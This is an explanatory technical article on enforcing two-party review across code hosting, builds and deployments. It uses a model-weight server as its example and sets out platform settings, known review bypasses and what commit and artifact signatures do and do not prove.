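# Enforcing two-party review in build and deployment pipelines

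## How a change reaches production and what two-party review protects

Two-party review requires at least two authorised people to agree to a change before it takes effect. Software companies also call it two-person review and apply it mostly to source code. One engineer writes a change, and another reads and approves it. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), the AI developer Anthropic compared the rule to a vault that opens only when two people bring two keys, and pointed to similar practices in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It recommended two-party review for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models.

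Software passes through a series of machines before it reaches users, and a reviewer approves it at only one of them. A company can require a second person to review every line of code and still run a program that only its author has seen, because someone built it from a different copy of the code or started it with different settings.

### The path of one change

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer works on the weight server, the program that holds the company's model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and passes them to the machines that answer users' requests. Anthropic noted in a May 2025 security report that thieves who copied the weights could run the model on their own machines, beyond the developer's monitoring and safeguards. One line in the server's code lists the services that may fetch the weights. The company is opening a new data centre, and the engineer wants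 to add its machines to that list.

She edits the line on her own computer, in a copy of the repository, which holds the source code and its history. She then saves the edit as a commit. In Git, a widely used version control system, a commit creates a new revision, which is a fixed snapshot of all the files. Git computes the revision's identifier from its content, so any later alteration gives a different identifier. An AI system now often writes the edit instead of a person. Clinton says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's model, Claude, writes about 80% of the code merged there.

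So far the edit hasn't changed anything for anyone else. To bring it into the shared code, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change that the hosting platform shows to reviewers as a comparison of old and new lines. Her pull request targets the main branch. A branch is a name that points to the latest revision in one line of development and moves forward as new revisions are added. Main is a protected branch, meaning the platform allows updates only under set rules. Here the rule is a required approval, so the platform blocks the merge until an eligible reviewer has approved the pull request.

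An approval from a stranger would add little. *Source*, part of the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), allows only a "trusted person" to approve changes, meaning a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve them. In the example, a colleague from the team that owns the weight server reads the comparison and approves the change. The engineer merges it, and main now points to a revision that contains her line.

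The server is still running the old code. A CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and deploys code, fetches the new revision, compiles it and runs the tests. It produces an artifact, in this case a container image, which packages the program with the software it needs to run. *Deploying Code* (Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues) defines a build broadly as any transformation of input artifacts into output artifacts. It recommends that every build also produce provenance, a signed record of the build's inputs, its outputs and the system that ran it.

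Deployment assigns the artifact to an environment. A configuration names the image to run and sets its options. The system that manages the company's machines then starts the program as a job under a service identity, which is the set of credentials the job uses to access data and other services. The storage system releases the weights to any job that presents the weight server's identity. The company can add an admission check that lets a job start only if its artifact and configuration meet a policy. Google runs such a check, called Binary Authorization for Borg, on its internal clusters.

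Code changes need a second person's approval even at a company that already guards its model weights, because the weight server reads the weights under its own service identity. In the system that Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and obtain a second party's authorisation, and the permission expires after a limited time. The weight server, however, needs access all day, and an engineer who isn't allowed to read the weights can still write the code it runs. If one person can change that code alone, they can bypass the two-party requirement for direct access. Anthropic also reported that, for repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, it had introduced additional reviews on some changes, mandatory signed commits and designated team ownership of critical paths.

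### Insiders, stolen accounts and mistakes

The engineer in the example is honest, and her line does what the pull request describes. A malicious insider could instead add her own machine to the list of services that may fetch the weights, and an outsider who had taken over the engineer's account could do the same in her name. An honest engineer in a hurry could make the new data centre's address range too broad, which would let in test machines that half the company can log in to.

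The hosting platform receives the same evidence from a malicious insider as from someone who has stolen an engineer's account: a valid login, a commit under the engineer's name and a request to merge. None of it shows who is at the keyboard or why. Stronger authentication makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't stop the rightful owner from misusing one. Google therefore defines insider risk to include both employees who abuse their access and external attackers who use an employee's credentials. Two-party review limits what any one account can do alone, so it constrains both without having to distinguish between them.

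Catching mistakes depends mostly on the second reader's attention. O'Reilly's *Writing Code* points out that even the best-trained engineers err, and an engineer who errs is not trying to get around the review. An attacker who can skip the review will skip it, so the reader's attention helps against an attacker only once enforcement is in place. Enforcement also catches some mistakes that happen after a successful review. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of a well-meaning engineer who unintentionally builds from code that includes unreviewed changes.

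How far a developer tries to defend against its own staff is a separate decision. The security standard that Anthropic reported on in 2025 covered "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. An engineer who can edit the weight server's code but cannot request access to its machines would seem to count as basic, and a code change is her most natural way into them.

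### Four conditions

The goal is that no single person can change what runs under the weight server's identity. It requires four things to be true at once:

1. At least two authorised people agreed to every revision on the protected branch.
2. The build system made the artifact from that revision and nothing else.
3. Only such artifacts, started with reviewed configurations, run under the service identity.
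4. The rules themselves change only by the same process.

A stronger control at one step of the pipeline does not make up for a missing control at another. If an engineer can deploy a program straight from her laptop, requiring three reviewers instead of one does not stop her from deploying unreviewed code.

If unreviewed code can reach the branch, every later step can work as designed and still ship it. SLSA's catalogue of threats includes the simplest case, in which an adversary pushes a change directly to main. The pipeline builds the malicious line faithfully, the provenance is accurate, and the artifact passes the admission check because it comes from the right repository. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. According to SLSA, two-person review could have caught this attack. The approval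 must also cover the final revision. Otherwise, the engineer could add a line after her colleague approved and merge code he had not agreed to. Every revision must meet the condition because each builds on the ones before it. A line added while the branch was unprotected for one afternoon stays in every later build until somebody removes it.

This condition is harder to meet for code from outside the company. Google verifies that an imported change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but often lacks the same review controls for each change that external developers made to the code. Two people may therefore have agreed to import a library for the weight server without having read its code.

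Suppose the branch contains only reviewed code, but an engineer compiles the server on her own machine from a copy with one extra line and uploads the result as the official image. Her colleague never approved that line. Requiring an automated system to build from the proper repository closes that gap, but the compiler, libraries and build options also shape the artifact. Spradlin and colleagues warn that a person who can set arbitrary compiler flags can completely change a program's behaviour without touching its source, so either the build system or a later check has to validate the flags. The build machines need protection too. In the SolarWinds attack, according to SLSA, intruders compromised the build platform and injected malicious behaviour during each build.

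A sound artifact protects the weights only if nothing else can run in its place. If the storage system releases weights to any job with the right identity, an engineer with permission to deploy can run a different program under that identity and collect them. Checking her permission would not stop her, so the environment has to check what she is deploying. Spradlin and colleagues advise verifying artifacts, not just people. If several jobs share an identity, the weights are only as safe as the least controlled job. Tying the condition to the identity also lets controls vary between jobs. Google, for example, lets development and test jobs that cannot reach sensitive data run with fewer controls, so engineers can experiment without needing a second person's approval for everything.

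Configuration needs the same two-party review as code because it can undo what the reviewers approved. An option that turns on a debugging mode, or points the weight server to a different list of permitted services, changes the server's behaviour without changing the reviewed code. By default, Google reviews a deployment's flags, arguments and parameters in the same way as code, though this is probably unusual. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never build a production program from a locally modified copy may deploy an unreviewed configuration without hesitation. They also count a storage bucket's access list as configuration. This matters for model weights because one person who can edit that list can grant read access to the weights without tampering with the server.

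Even with all of these controls in place, a single administrator may be able to switch them off. The administrator could suspend the required approval, merge a change and restore the setting a few minutes later, or add their own account to the bypass list, which exempts people, teams or programs from the branch's rules. The remedy is to treat the rules as code, so that changing the admission policy or the pipeline's definition also requires a second person. Google handles its deployment policies this way. Spradlin and colleagues consider locking the automation against its own administrators the most challenging part. They advise listing every way an administrator could make a change without review, such as editing the pipeline directly or logging in to the machine it runs on, and finding a mitigation for each.

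Probably no organisation meets this condition completely, because somebody has to operate the hosting platform and somebody has to hold the keys that sign provenance. Under SLSA's guiding principles, some platforms have to be trusted, but there should be few of them. Companies also deliberately keep a "breakglass" procedure, which lets an engineer bypass the policy when she needs to deploy at once during an outage. While it is in use, one person can run unreviewed code, and the only protection is an alarm and a later audit. Spradlin and colleagues want such events to be rare, because a malicious deployment would be harder to notice among frequent ones.

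### What the rule cannot do

The weights can still be stolen even when all four conditions hold. Two employees working together can satisfy the rule if one writes the malicious line and the other approves it, and every later check then passes. An attacker who has taken over two employees' accounts can do the same without an accomplice, because the rule requires two people but the platforms count accounts. Spradlin and colleagues list both as limits of code review. Requiring a third approval increases the number of people or accounts an attacker needs, but the same attacks remain possible and every honest change takes longer.

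A reviewer may also approve a change without reading it. The platform records which authorised account approved which revision, and when, but the record is the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or two seconds. Technical controls can make careful review more likely but can't guarantee it. SLSA requires the platform to show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do, and Google requires approval from the owners of the affected system, who have reason to care about it. Whether they understand the change depends on working culture and on how much they have to review in a day.

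Even careful reviewers miss some flaws. In the "hypocrite commits" episode, researchers submitted flawed patches to the Linux kernel to see whether its reviewers would notice, and two-person review caught most of the vulnerabilities but not all, according to SLSA. Review still forces an attacker to disguise the change, which takes effort and raises the risk of discovery. In the weight server's list of permitted services, a reviewer would probably question an unfamiliar outside address but might not question an entry that looks like one more data centre.

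Anthropic now relies on several automated reviewers for much of its code and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Clinton cites the shortcomings of human review as one reason for this. The company estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

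## Required approvals on code hosting platforms and how they are bypassed

A hosting platform stops one person from changing a protected branch alone only if it is configured to do so. Several of the important settings are off by default, so one person may still be able to change a branch that looks protected.

### The merge rule as a condition

Call the proposed revision r. Let A be the set of people who approved exactly r, E the set of people eligible to approve it, and W the set containing its author and the last person to push to it (to push is to upload commits to the platform). The platform should allow the merge only if

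|(A ∩ E) \ W| ≥ k

At least k eligible people, none of them the author or the last pusher, must have approved that exact revision. Usually k can be 1, because the author has already agreed to the change by proposing it. That works only if the organisation trusts the author, so an earlier version of SLSA required two approvals when the proposer was not a trusted person.

### GitHub's settings

GitHub, Microsoft's code hosting platform, protects branches through branch protection rules and the newer rulesets. Neither requires approval by default. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new branch protection rule blocks only deletion of the branch and force pushes, which overwrite its history. Rulesets have an option to require a pull request before merging, but GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that this option alone does not require anyone to approve the pull request.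 An administrator must also set the number of required approvals, which is the k in the condition. A new ruleset also has no effect until someone changes its status from disabled to active, as GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* explains.

Anyone with write access to the repository can give a required approval. At a company where every engineer has write access, someone from the billing team could approve a change to the weight server. An administrator can narrow this by requiring approval from code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. If a file has several owners, GitHub accepts approval from any one of them, so making a team of two hundred the owner of the weight server would add little protection. Rulesets can also require approvals from up to 15 chosen teams, each for its own set of files, with up to ten approvals per team. If a team's number is zero,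 GitHub adds the team to the pull request for visibility but doesn't wait for its approval.

GitHub never lets people approve pull requests they opened themselves, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. No setting is needed to enforce this part of two-party review.

Meeting the "exactly r" condition requires changing the default settings. By default, an approval stays valid when someone pushes more commits. If an administrator turns on stale approval dismissal, GitHub records the diff (the comparison of old and new lines) at approval and cancels the approval if the diff later changes. A separate setting requires someone other than the last pusher to approve the most recent push.

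A branch protection rule doesn't apply to the repository's administrators unless they select "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". A ruleset instead has a bypass list, which can contain administrators, other roles, teams and GitHub Apps (programs that act on a repository with their own permissions). According to GitHub, an entry on the list can let someone push straight to the branch, or only let them merge pull requests that don't meet the rules. The second option leaves a pull request and an audit log entry, but the person can still merge a change without anyone else's approval.

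Repository administrators can normally edit their repository's rules, so a company that wants to constrain them has to set the rules somewhere administrators can't change them. GitHub's *About rulesets* says that customers on the Team and Enterprise plans can define rulesets that cover many repositories in an organisation, and *Managing rulesets for a repository* says that nobody can edit these from the repository's settings. Where several rulesets cover one branch, GitHub combines them and applies the strictest version of each rule, so a repository administrator can add requirements but can't loosen the organisation's. By contrast, only one branch protection rule can apply at a time, and GitHub says it can be difficult to know which.

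Measuring how widely companies enforce review would require checking all of these settings together, because a count of repositories with protected branches would include many that require no approvals or exempt every administrator.

### A reviewer who edits and then approves

Suppose the weight server's repository requires one approval and dismisses approvals when new commits are pushed. The engineer has opened her pull request for the new data centre, and her colleague is reviewing it. He has write access to the repository, so he can push to her branch, as reviewers often do to fix a typo without asking for another round of review. He pushes a commit that adds another address to the list of permitted services, then approves the pull request and merges it.

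GitHub counts the colleague's approval because he didn't open the pull request, and the approval isn't stale because he gave it after his own push. The engineer may never have seen the extra address, and her colleague is the only person who agreed to it. Under the condition, W should include him, but GitHub includes only the engineer.

Requiring approval of the most recent push closes the gap. GitHub announced the setting as a way to require approval from "someone other than the last pusher", so the colleague's approval of his own commit is no longer enough. The engineer can't approve the change either, because she opened the pull request, so a third person has to review it, which is a burden for a small team.

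The setting still covers only the last push. If the engineer later pushes a small correction, she becomes the last pusher, and a new approval from her colleague would seem to satisfy the rule even though he wrote the extra address. Two people have then agreed to the address only if she read the commits already on her branch before adding her own. Requiring two approvals would solve this, since at least one would have to come from somebody else. Barring everyone who added commits from approving would also work.

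GitHub presents last-push approval as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, because it lets their earlier approvals stand. It considers dismissing stale approvals safer if the worry is that someone will "hijack" an approved pull request by adding unapproved content. A sensitive repository needs both settings, since dismissal removes approvals given before an edit, and last-push approval stops people from approving their own edits. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules*, the standard for its repositories, requires both settings and forbids bypassing required pull requests, but leaves review by code owners optional.

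### GitLab and Gerrit

The table compares GitHub's defaults with those of GitLab, a competing hosting platform, and Gerrit, an open-source code review system. It draws on GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* and Gerrit's *Review Labels*.

| By default | GitHub | GitLab | Gerrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the author's own approval count? | No | No, but the author can often override this | Apparently yes, if the author has permission to vote +2 |
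| Does approval count from someone who added commits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does an approval survive later edits to the code? | Yes | No | No |

GitLab's approval settings are available only on its paid tiers. Unless the project prevents it, the author of a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) can edit that request's approval rules and so override the ban on approving their own work. Even if the project prevents such edits, its maintainers can still change the project's own list of approval rules. Only an administrator of the whole GitLab installation can lock that list. GitLab's *Merge request approvals* describes these installation-wide settings, which maintainers can't override and which are similar to organisation-level rulesets on GitHub.

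GitLab has an option to bar everyone who added commits from approving, which would have stopped the colleague in the example. However, the option may fail after a rebase, which reapplies a branch's commits on top of newer code. Git records both an author, who wrote the commit, and a committer, who last applied it. If another person rebases the branch, Git records that person as the committer, and GitLab warns that the original committer might then be able to approve. GitLab's *Add option to prevent merge request approval*, a request on the company's issue tracker, proposes barring the commits' authors as well. A rebase leaves the author's name in place, but people can enter a false one unless the platform checks it.

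In Gerrit, each new version of a change is a patch set, and reviewers vote on it from −2 to +2. The standard rule allows a merge if the latest patch set has at least one +2 and the change has no −2. A −2 blocks the change until the reviewer who gave it withdraws it. On GitHub, anyone with write access can dismiss an absent reviewer's objection unless an administrator restricts who can do so.

The standard Gerrit rule does not restrict who casts the +2. In *Gerrit 3.7.x Submit Requirements*, Panda (2023) told Gerrit's discussion group that after an upgrade from version 2.14 to 3.7.1, the owner of a change could approve and merge it alone. He fixed this by requiring the +2 to come from someone other than the uploader of the latest patch set. This is only one person's report, but it agrees with the documented default and shows that an upgrade can weaken a rule nobody has changed.

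Gerrit's developers chose to discount approval from the uploader, rather than from the change's original owner or the author. In a note on the code for this check, they wrote that discounting the owner's approval instead would let anyone hijack a change by uploading a new patch set and then approving it. Discounting the author's would let people approve their own uploads of code copied from somebody else. Gerrit now also offers a stricter test, described in *Configuring Submit Requirements*, which discounts approvals from the uploader, the author and the committer. Because this test considers only the latest patch set, a reviewer who edited an earlier one can still approve after somebody else uploads a new one.

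### One person behind two approvals

SLSA's catalogue of threats includes some that these settings do not cover. In one example, an adversary opens a pull request from a secondary account and approves it from a primary one. The organisation has to make sure that nobody controls two accounts with review rights. SLSA's earlier rule about untrusted proposers also helps, because a pull request from an unfamiliar secondary account would need two approvals and the adversary could supply only one. GitLab can require people to re-enter their password before approving, which should help against someone who has taken over a logged-in session but not against someone who owns both accounts.

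The account that gives the second approval often belongs to a program. According to SLSA, an engineer who controls a robot account with review rights can use it to approve her own changes. She doesn't need to steal a password if she can edit the script that the robot runs. SLSA recommends keeping track of everyone who both has review rights and can control such a robot. The organisation can then stop robots from contributing and reviewing, or require more human approvals where they do. Robots that write code pose a similar problem. If a robot regenerates a file every night and merges it without review, anyone who compromises the robot can change the file, so SLSA asks for review by two people, not counting the robot. Gerrit has a condition that ignores votes from service accounts and requires approval from every human reviewer on the change.

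The most common robot that can approve pull requests on GitHub is GitHub Actions, the platform's built-in automation. It runs workflows, which are scripts stored in the repository, so an engineer with write access could write one that approved her own pull request. In January 2022 GitHub introduced a setting that lets an organisation stop Actions from approving pull requests, but left such approvals valid by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. In May 2022 it extended the setting to creating pull requests (GitHub, 2022). An engineer can approve her own code if a workflow opens the pull request, because GitHub bars only the account that opened a pull request from approving it.

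According to GitHub, workflows in a new organisation now cannot create or approve pull requests by default. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, rates allowing them to do so as a high-severity problem, but still describes it as GitHub's default. That is probably true only for older organisations that never changed the setting, so those are the ones that need to check it. GitHub also does not count approvals by Copilot, its AI assistant, towards the required number.

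Some companies check approvals with their own program, which reports the result to GitHub as a status check, a pass or fail mark that GitHub can require before a merge. According to GitHub, by default any person or program with write access can set these marks. An engineer could therefore mark her own change as passing unless an administrator requires the check to come from a specific app.

### Code that the reviewer never saw

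Some organisations don't require review for types of files they consider harmless. SLSA gives the example of a company that requires two-person review for everything except documentation, which it defines as files ending in ".md". An adversary can then submit a malicious program named help.md without review, and a person or an automated job later runs it. SLSA recommends removing such exceptions. They can be hard to spot on GitHub, where a later pattern in the file list for a team's required approval can remove the requirement for a file that an earlier pattern protects.

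GitHub can dismiss stale approvals so that changes made after approval need a new review, but until June 2023 users could bypass this by creating the merge commit themselves. A merge commit joins two lines of development, and GitHub normally creates it when merging a pull request. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that the platform accepted a merge commit created on a user's own computer if it joined the right parents, even if it contained unreviewed changes. GitHub now rejects such a commit unless its contents exactly match the merge that the platform would have made. This check applies only to branches that dismiss stale approvals or require approval of the last push.

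The same 2023 update stopped GitHub from adding up approvals from separate pull requests that contained the same commit and targeted the same branch. Under the old behavior, a change could reach the required number of approvals even if no single pull request had. Each approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. SLSA describes a related attack in which an adversary copies a repository, gets a change approved in the copy by an accomplice whom the original project doesn't trust, and then submits it to the original as reviewed code. To prevent this, the original project has to require its own review.

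A reviewer can also approve the right revision without being able to see what it changes. If someone replaces an image, many tools show only that a binary file has changed, so the reviewer cannot tell that the new image contains a malicious message. Under SLSA, the review system should display images along with their embedded data, and show where symbolic links (files that point to other files) lead. This solves the problem only for formats that the system can display.

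The most technical of these evasions hides a malicious commit in a branch's history. An adversary opens a pull request in which commit X is malicious and commit Y undoes it. Reviewers normally see the net difference between the branch and main, so neither commit's changes appear, and they approve a pull request that looks harmless. An ordinary merge then adds both commits to main's history. The latest revision is clean, but everyone who copies the repository also receives X and can check it out. The risk grows if the company's build or deployment checks accept any revision reachable from main, as SLSA allows for released software, because X would pass even though no reviewer has seen it.

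SLSA's remedy is to squash each pull request into one new commit containing exactly the difference that the reviewer saw. GitHub's "Require linear history" setting does not ensure this, because it also permits rebase merges, which copy the commits over one by one and would let X reach main. SLSA allows rebase merges only if every commit is reviewed separately. Administrators can use a ruleset to make squashing the only permitted merge type. If the branch also requires signed commits, only the pull request's author can squash and merge it on GitHub's website.

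### Administrators and silent exemptions

To stop an administrator from briefly suspending a rule, SLSA calls for platform controls such as a second person's approval of administrative actions, or at least for audit logs that show the change. Organisation-level rulesets take the power to suspend rules away from repository administrators, but someone at the organisation level still has it. This leaves the company with fewer people to watch, and their rule changes should be rare enough for a second person to check each one.

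Whether a bypass can be detected depends on how the exemption works. A standard bypass on GitHub requires a deliberate action and leaves a prominent record, and administrators can filter a repository's history of rule checks to show only bypasses. Gerrit similarly marks a change as "forced" if someone pushed it past review. In September 2025, however, GitHub added an "exempt" status that leaves no such signal. The platform silently skips the rules for an exempt person, team or app (GitHub, *New ruleset bypass type*, 2025). GitHub recommends this status for trusted, high-volume automation, such as programs that move code between repositories.

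Exempting a robot account from bypass alerts is convenient because a migration could otherwise produce thousands of alerts and bury the one that mattered. But an exempt robot can change the branch without review and without triggering an alert, and so can anyone who controls it. An organisation that relies on alerts to catch bypasses has to check its list of exemptions separately and require a second person to approve any addition to it.

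An adversary may also try to remove the evidence afterwards. In another of SLSA's examples, someone merges a malicious commit, waits for a release and then force-pushes an older history over main to erase the record of the commit. GitHub blocks force pushes to protected branches by default. Tags, which label specific commits with names such as "release 1.2", need separate protection. If an adversary can move a release's tag to an unreviewed commit, everyone who asks for that release gets that code, even though main hasn't changed.

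### Fresh approval in a busy repository

The strictest reading of "exactly r" would require a new approval after any change to the proposed revision. SLSA describes this as an optional control for repositories with the very highest security needs. Under this control, every edit cancels all approvals, but the same reviewers may approve again.

Requiring reviewers to approve the exact revision that a merge would produce is unworkable in a busy repository, because that revision changes whenever somebody else merges first. SLSA gives the example of a team that tries to merge 60 changes an hour. The main branch then changes about once a minute, and between changes the platform would have to produce a new comparison and a reviewer would have to read it. If merges arrive at random at that rate, the chance that a ten-minute review finishes before the next merge is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

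Platforms avoid most of this burden by checking only whether the diff has changed. GitLab computes a fingerprint of the diff and keeps approvals while the fingerprint stays the same. Gerrit copies votes to a new patch set if its commit message and diff, including the surrounding lines, match those of the old one. GitHub usually preserves approvals when newer code on main brings no new changes into the pull request.

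This is a sensible compromise, but the effect of a diff can depend on code outside it. Suppose the engineer's approved line adds a group of machines called "storage-east" to the list of services permitted to access the weights. While she waits to merge, someone else merges a reviewed change that adds test machines to "storage-east". Once she merges, the test machines can access the weights without anyone having agreed to it, even though two people agreed to each change. An insider could exploit this by splitting a harmful change into two harmless-looking halves and sending them to different reviewers. Automated tests on the combined revision can catch some of these cases if they check which machines can access the weights.

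Merge trains give reviewers more time by making main move less often. The platform adds each approved change to a buffer branch, the train, and later merges the whole train into main. If main moves only once an hour, a ten-minute review that starts at a random moment has a five-in-six chance of finishing before the next merge. If the team finds a problem on the train, it usually abandons that train and reapplies the approved changes to a new one. GitHub's version is the merge queue, which tests each pull request together with the latest code on the target branch and the pull requests ahead of it, so authors don't have to keep updating their branches by hand.

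A merge train creates a revision that no one has approved. The reviewer approved the change as it would look if merged into main alone, but the final revision also contains the other changes on the train, and its identifier doesn't exist until the train has finished. SLSA states that no person or automated check can approve that revision in advance. It calls for organisations to protect the train as they would a build, and requires the platform to issue an attestation, a signed statement that the final revision is identical to the result of applying each approved change in order. Read strictly, the condition |(A ∩ E) \ W| ≥ k is false for every revision that a train produces, so anyone checking that two people agreed has to rely on the platform's signature.

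## What commit and artifact signatures prove about review

A digital signature lets anyone with the right public key check which key signed a piece of data and whether the data has changed since. A build system could check signatures itself instead of trusting the hosting platform to have enforced its rules. However, most signatures in a software pipeline come from a single key, and proving two-party review requires evidence that two people took part.

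### What a commit signature covers

When the engineer signs the commit that adds the new data centre to the weight server's list of permitted services, Git first assembles the commit as a short text containing the identifiers of the file tree and parent commits, the author, the committer and the message. Her signing program signs that text with her private key. Git then inserts the signature into the text and hashes the result to get the commit's identifier. Changing a file or an earlier commit afterwards would invalidate the signature, because the tree identifier depends on every file and the parent identifiers depend on all the earlier history.

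A commit's identifier is a hash that covers its signature, so encoding the same signature differently changes the identifier. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that anyone can use this to copy a signed commit under a new identifier without having the private key. The copy has the same files and metadata, and its signature is still valid. GitHub marked such copies as "Verified" for every GPG and S/MIME signature type that Ginesin tested. An attacker can't use a copy to bring in unreviewed code, because its content is identical. But a copy of a known malicious commit gets past a blocklist that contains only the original's identifier, and review records filed under one identifier may not match the other. Ginesin recommends that tools convert signatures to a standard encoding before relying on a commit's identifier.

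### How a platform decides to show "Verified"

When the engineer pushes her signed commit, GitHub checks the signature. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, it checks GPG and SSH signatures against the keys she has added to her account, and S/MIME signatures against a public list of trusted certificate authorities. If the check succeeds, GitHub shows "Verified" next to the commit. For GPG and SSH, the badge connects the commit to an account, so someone who has taken over the account could probably add their own key and get the badge for commits the engineer never saw.

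The author, committer, pusher and approver of a commit can be four different people. Git records only the author and the committer. According to GitLab's *Signed commits*, signing verifies only the committer's identity. A commit with a false author name can therefore still carry a valid signature. GitHub's vigilant mode partly addresses this. If the author has turned it on but someone else committed the change, GitHub marks the commit "Partially verified", because the signature doesn't show that the author consented. According to GitHub, a branch that requires signed commits still accepts these commits.

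The signature doesn't cover the push either, because Git signs commits and tags but not the pointers that make up branches. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that a hostile Git server can move a branch back to an older commit and every signature will still verify. If the team fixed a security hole in the weight server last week, the Git server could restore the vulnerable code without forging a signature. Tag pointers have the same weakness. In March 2025 an attacker used a leaked credential to point almost every tag of tj-actions/changed-files to a single malicious commit. About 23,000 repositories used this workflow component.

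A commit does not identify who approved it. GitHub has separate settings for requiring signatures and requiring approvals, so a branch that requires only signatures would accept a signed change that no second person had seen.

Signatures can expose impersonation, but only if someone checks them. In March 2021 an attacker pushed two commits to the PHP project's own Git server under the names of two of its developers. The commits were unsigned, and the server did not require signatures.

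### Signatures on web merges

If the engineer merges her pull request in the browser, GitHub can't sign with her private key because the key stays on her computer. An ordinary merge keeps her signed commit and adds a merge commit, which GitHub signs with its own key. A squash merge replaces her commits with a new one that GitHub signs, so her signature never reaches main. A rebase merge copies her commits without any signature. GitHub says it can't sign the copies on her behalf, and can't sign them as its own because it didn't truly create them.

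GitHub's signature proves that GitHub created the commit. Anyone relying on it must trust that GitHub correctly identified the person who clicked the merge button, applied the branch's rules and combined the right changes. On a well-configured branch, GitHub's signature may be better evidence of review than the engineer's, because GitHub will have checked for an approval. But GitHub also signs web commits in repositories that require no approval, so its signature alone doesn't show that approval was required.

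A platform signature also gives little protection against a stolen account. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a contributor to Top.gg, a directory of Discord bots, and added a malicious commit through GitHub's web interface. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, infer from the use of the web interface that the attackers didn't have the contributor's SSH key. Requiring signed commits would probably not have stopped them, since GitHub signs web commits automatically.

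A hosting platform can turn unsigned commits into a signed one when it merges them. Mergify's *(Un)signed commits* reports that a squash merge through GitHub's API did this, although the web interface led users to expect otherwise. The signed-commit rule therefore guarantees that the branch receives signed commits, but not that their authors signed anything. A squash merge on GitLab also creates a new signed commit, according to GitLab's *Update and clarify signed commits behavior*. Atlassian's Bitbucket enforces signing when someone pushes. According to Atlassian's *Require signed commits*, Bitbucket exempts pull requests made in the web interface until it can sign them itself.

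GitLab has an option that stops people from approving merge requests they added commits to. It normally identifies those people by the committer field, but when GitLab signs a web commit, that field can name GitLab instead of the person. For these commits, GitLab uses the author field.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

GPG, SSH and S/MIME keys usually last for months or years, so a thief who copies one can keep signing until somebody notices. The owner of a GPG key can set an expiry date or revoke the key. SSH keys are simpler to create but have neither feature. GitHub lets people sign with the same SSH key they use to log in, and a thief who steals such a key could both push and sign. Using separate keys avoids this. With S/MIME, an organisation issues the keys to its staff.

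GitHub used to mark every commit signed with an expired or revoked key as "Unverified", including honest ones. *Improved verification of historic Git commit signatures* (GitHub, 2022) announced that these commits would count as verified unless the key was compromised. GitHub now stores a permanent record when it first verifies a commit and doesn't revise it if the key's owner later revokes the key. If an engineer discovers that someone stole her key a month ago, revoking it won't remove the "Verified" badge from the thief's commits. Her company has to find those commits itself, though GitHub's record of when it verified each one should narrow the search.

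Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. With gitsign, its tool for commits, signing works as follows:

1. The engineer makes a commit, and her browser opens a login page for an identity provider such as Google or GitHub.
2. Gitsign creates a temporary key, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the key to her login identity.
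3. Gitsign signs the commit and records the signature in Rekor, a public append-only log.

The certificate is valid for about ten minutes. Rekor lets a verifier confirm later that the certificate was valid when the engineer signed. A thief who copies the temporary key therefore has only minutes to use it, and nobody needs to revoke it. But someone who takes over the engineer's login can obtain new certificates until her company disables the account.

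A verifier also has to specify whose signature it expects. Sigstore's *Gitsign* warns that Git's built-in verification command confirms that a signature is valid and appears in Rekor, but not who made it. Since the public service accepts ordinary Google accounts, a stranger's signature could pass. Sigstore recommends its own command, which also checks the signer's identity and login provider. That command compares the signer with the committer named in the commit only if an extra setting is turned on.

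GitHub shows gitsign commits as "Unverified" because it doesn't trust Sigstore's certificate authority and would treat the ten-minute certificates as expired. A branch that requires verified signatures would presumably reject these commits. A company that wants to use gitsign and require verified signatures would have to verify them with its own program.

The verification program can have flaws too. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-44309* (2026) describes one in gitsign, which checked a re-encoded version of each commit instead of the bytes that Git had stored. With a deliberately malformed commit, gitsign could verify one set of files while Git gave the user another. The OSV database's *CVE-2026-44309* lists version 0.16.0 as the fix.

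### Signatures on artifacts

Cosign is Sigstore's tool for signing container images and other files. It can sign with an ordinary key or with a temporary one tied to an identity, which can be that of a build workflow. According to Chainguard, a software security company, GitHub automatically gives its workflows short-lived tokens, which Sigstore accepts in place of a person's login.

A company can check an image's signature and signer before running it. In *How to Integrate with GitHub + Sigstore for Image Signature Validation*, a guide from the security vendor Sysdig, administrators specify who vouched for the signer's identity and a pattern the identity must match, such as a workflow's path or an email address. A loose pattern could allow an image from any workflow in the company.

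A valid signature from the official build workflow proves that the workflow signed exactly this weight server image, but not which source code went into it. If the engineer could run the same workflow on her own unreviewed branch, it would sign the resulting image too, and a check that looks only at the workflow's name would accept it.

Build provenance can identify the source revision an image was built from. However, *gittuf a signed log for git refs* points out that an attestation can name the source commit without recording whether that commit was ever a legitimate tip of its branch. To show that the image's source was reviewed, the company needs a separate signed statement that two people agreed to the revision.

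### Signing the approval itself

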